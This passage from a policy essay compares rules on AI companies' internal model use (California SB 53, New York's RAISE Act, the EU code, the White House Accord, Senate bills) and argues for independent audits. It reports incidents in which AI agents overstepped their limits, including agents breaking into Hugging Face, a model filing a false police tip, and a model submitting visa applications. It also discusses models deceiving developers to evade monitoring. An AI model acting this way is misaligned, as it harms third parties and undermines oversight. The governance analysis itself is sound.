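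Google left France out and ran the test for about two and a half months in the other eight countries. In March 2025, it reported that hiding the news had not measurably changed its advertising revenue and had reduced use of the search engine by 0.8%. Publishers had reason to distrust these results, because Google could use them in negotiations over payment and only Google had the underlying data. But stopping the test everywhere would have left unanswered a question that publishers and governments had been arguing over for years.

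The publishers protected themselves better than those in Facebook's six-country test because Google announced its test in advance, the publishers had an association that could afford lawyers, and Google had already made legal commitments that the test might break. The owner of a computer system that an internal AI agent might reach usually has none of these advantages, and can't ask a court to stop a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

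### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are the main rules that mention internal use. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026. New York has since amended its law to follow California's more closely, and the table shows the amended version.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
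|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Broadly the same companies, for models developed or used in New York | Companies that signed it, for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Confidential summary every three months | A safety framework, plus a report on each model that covers its use in developing or checking other models |
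| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks, and an anonymous channel | None in this law | A promise not to retaliate, alongside general EU whistleblower law |
| Verification | None by an independent party | None by an independent party, but developers must register | Outside evaluators for some tests, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office can examine models |
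| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act behind the code |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Commission could fine developers from August 2026 |

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the AI Act in some other way, insofar as the Act covers its internal models at all.

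The maximum fine for a developer with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million in the EU but $1 million in California, or 0.01% of revenue. A company that expected to gain a week on its competitors by skipping an assessment could easily afford California's fine. Its executives might care more about a public finding that they broke the law, but somebody would first have to discover the breach.

California's deadline for reporting incidents also covers fewer incidents than it appears to. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, count only if they cause death or injury. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, the most relevant to internal use, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get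 around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under that definition, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and it is debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police was almost certainly too minor to qualify. The EU's code would suit the Hugging Face case better, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and doesn't require an injury. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they never start for incidents a company misses because it doesn't search its old transcripts.

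No developer seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far, and New York's law isn't in force yet. The closest thing to a case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of the framework and said it had complied. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because both the framework and the model's system card were public. If a model were used only inside the company, outsiders could read the framework but would have no account of the model to compare it with.

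From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without naming companies. If the first summary contains no incidents from a year like 2026, that will be stronger evidence about the law's definition of an incident than about the models. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The office's treatment of borderline incidents could be an early example, since other states will probably copy whatever it accepts.

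### What an internal-use report should contain

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what a company has to disclose about internal use, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A developer could send California a page stating that it had assessed the risks and found them low.

Two guides are meant to fill this gap. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. They want companies to write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it why that use is safe. The report would cover misbehavior by the model separately from misuse by insiders. They note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a report due only at the announcement would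 have come after that whole period.

Charnock and colleagues describe the contents in more detail. They include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as research, evaluation or producing training data, even if the public can also use it. This is sensible because the model that sent the false tip in Philadelphia was one that Anthropic sells. They sort the information into four categories. The table below applies their split between public summaries and confidential details, and adds the insider-threat measures from Maheshwari and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues leave some of the exact boundaries between public and confidential information open.

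| Category | What the public could see | What should go only to regulators or trusted assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking, and scores on research benchmarks | Exact computing power for internal models, and plans for unreleased ones |
| Use | Kinds of task, and roughly how much people supervise them | Which training systems a model can change, and how long it works alone |
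| Safeguards | Types of monitoring, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them | How each monitor works, and weaknesses the company hasn't fixed |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, and the planned response to worrying behavior | Who has access to what, audit details, and signs of insider threats |

The insider-threat information is the clearest case for secrecy. A list of the employees who can copy a model and the points where monitoring is weak would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. A regulator that can't protect such a list shouldn't keep a copy, but could inspect it at the company's offices.

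If a company will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would first ask what worrying behavior it monitors and how it will respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last answer is probably the most informative because it is a number. A company could truthfully say for years that "humans remain closely involved" while the share of reviewed changes fell from 90% to 5%.

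They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Tying reports to system cards would be easier for companies, but would miss ongoing work that doesn't lead to a particular release. If a system's risks had barely changed, its report could mostly confirm the previous one, which would limit the paperwork. They expect the heaviest burden to come at the start, when a company has to list every model it uses internally, but a company that finds this hard probably needs the list.

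Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify the reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later be used against them. That reasoning is fair for public statements but less convincing for a confidential summary that only one state office reads, particularly if the office has no right to inspect the models. A duty to report can also discourage a company from investigating too closely, as lawsuits may have done at Meta.

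### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which the White House now lists SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

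1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The first layer includes making sure models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Because it applies during training, it could cover a model the company never releases, and it avoids the argument over what "extensively" means.

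The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board is less firm. The White House wrote that companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

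Under these dates, companies will hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist. An auditor's help in writing the standards might be useful, but the auditor would then be judging its own work. Stan also reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published dates also leave open who can edit an auditor's findings and whether the public will see any of them. Both questions mattered a great deal in METR's assessments.

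All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a company publicly promised an audit and never arranged one, the FTC might be able to bring a complaint that it had deceived consumers, as the agency has often done to enforce privacy promises. That would be an awkward way to enforce a safety rule, and the FTC would have to choose to bring the case.

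Voluntary arrangements can still put some pressure on companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. A company that reports late risks annoying the government, and nobody can say in advance what the consequences will be.

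An earlier arrangement wouldn't help with internal-only models, because it provides for review only before a release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order that lets companies show the government their models for up to 30 days before release but doesn't let the government block a launch.

### The bills in Congress

Senators had been negotiating something stronger. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), which came out on the morning the accord was signed. The talks were already in trouble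 before the signing, so the accord did not cause that trouble. Two days after the signing, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) described how an objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner, DETOUR's original sponsor.

Three bills under discussion in early December would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

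| Bill | Who would test models | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or outside deployment | Federal safety standards, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A license before a company can release an advanced model |
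| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards |

SAFE is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as requiring tests before internal deployment. It could also let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and so in effect ban fully automated research. Its liability rule would help those who, like Hugging Face, never agreed to anything. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, a developer releasing a model every 110 days could go through about five generations before the main duties began.

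In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described a version of FRONTIER with independent audits and uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill has since changed, and its original Republican sponsor is not formally sponsoring the new version. Adam Schiff, the senator behind MONITOR, compared AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wrote in September that Congress had failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and he called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

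All three bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. If they expire, their sponsors will have to start again, as DETOUR's sponsors did twice. AI legislation may do better than DETOUR because it has more public attention, but larger companies with more at stake are also trying to shape it.

### Which duties are missing

Europe's platform rules are the most complete set to compare with the rules for internal models. In this table, "internal models" refers to binding duties covering such models that are in force or about to be.

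| Duty | Large platforms in the EU | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Yearly risk assessments, which the platform later publishes with redactions | Mostly confidential summaries in California and New York, and reports to the AI Office in the EU |
| Give access | To regulators and vetted researchers | To the AI Office, if the AI Act covers the model. No equivalent in the state laws |
| Be audited | Every year | No yearly outside audit |
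| Obtain approval | No, but they must assess critical changes before launch | No. California and New York require a review before "extensive" internal use |

Platform law's reporting duties have a reasonable counterpart for internal AI models, although the public sees much less of what is reported. The largest gap that platform law could fill is the lack of independent verification. If a California developer tells the state that it monitors every internal agent, no outsider has a duty to check. The accord provides for an auditor, and METR has seen a good deal by invitation, but a company can end either arrangement.

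Prior approval is also missing, but platform governance offers no precedent for it. The Digital Services Act doesn't require it, and DETOUR would have given the decision to a board that the company chose. The French court intervened before Google's test began, but only because Google had announced its plans. The case for approving internal models in advance has to rest on the harm they could do and on the example of industries such as nuclear power, where the law has long required permission.

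Opponents of adding these duties have several good arguments, the most obvious of which is delay. A 30-day wait before each new model's internal use would take up about 27% of a 110-day release cycle. The wait would also delay some safety work, since companies use their newest models to find security flaws and monitor other models. Competitors in countries without the rule would not have to wait. If the approval requirement applied to "deployment", companies would also have a reason to call the same work "training" to avoid it.

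Few people outside the AI companies can judge whether a new model is safe to connect to a training system, and the companies can usually pay them more than a regulator can. A regulator that doesn't understand a model may approve it anyway, and the company can then point to the approval when something goes wrong. American Action Forum's complaint about DETOUR also applies here. A vague power to block dangerous models would give officials wide discretion over some of the world's most valuable companies, and they might use it to reward friends or punish critics.

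These arguments count more against approval than against verification. An audit can run while the company keeps working, so it causes little delay, and an auditor who only reports findings has less power to abuse. The main danger is a repeat of PwC's assessment of Facebook. A law could reduce that danger by copying the stricter terms that have applied to Facebook's assessor since 2020 and by giving auditors the unredacted material.

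A compromise on approval might borrow from merger law. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and they can go ahead if it doesn't object. An AI developer could similarly notify the regulator and wait a week before giving a declared model one of a few dangerous permissions, such as permission to start training runs. Most notices would need no decision, so the regulator could concentrate on the few that looked risky. No law seems to require this for internal models yet, so a week is a guess at the right wait.

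Notice would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator reading OpenAI's plan in June would have learned about a hacking evaluation with agents that were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, and might well have let it go ahead. An auditor who checked the plan against the logs would have had a better chance of finding the problem. If Congress or a state can add only one of the missing duties soon, it should probably be the audit, because a regulator that approves plans without an audit is relying on the company's description of itself.
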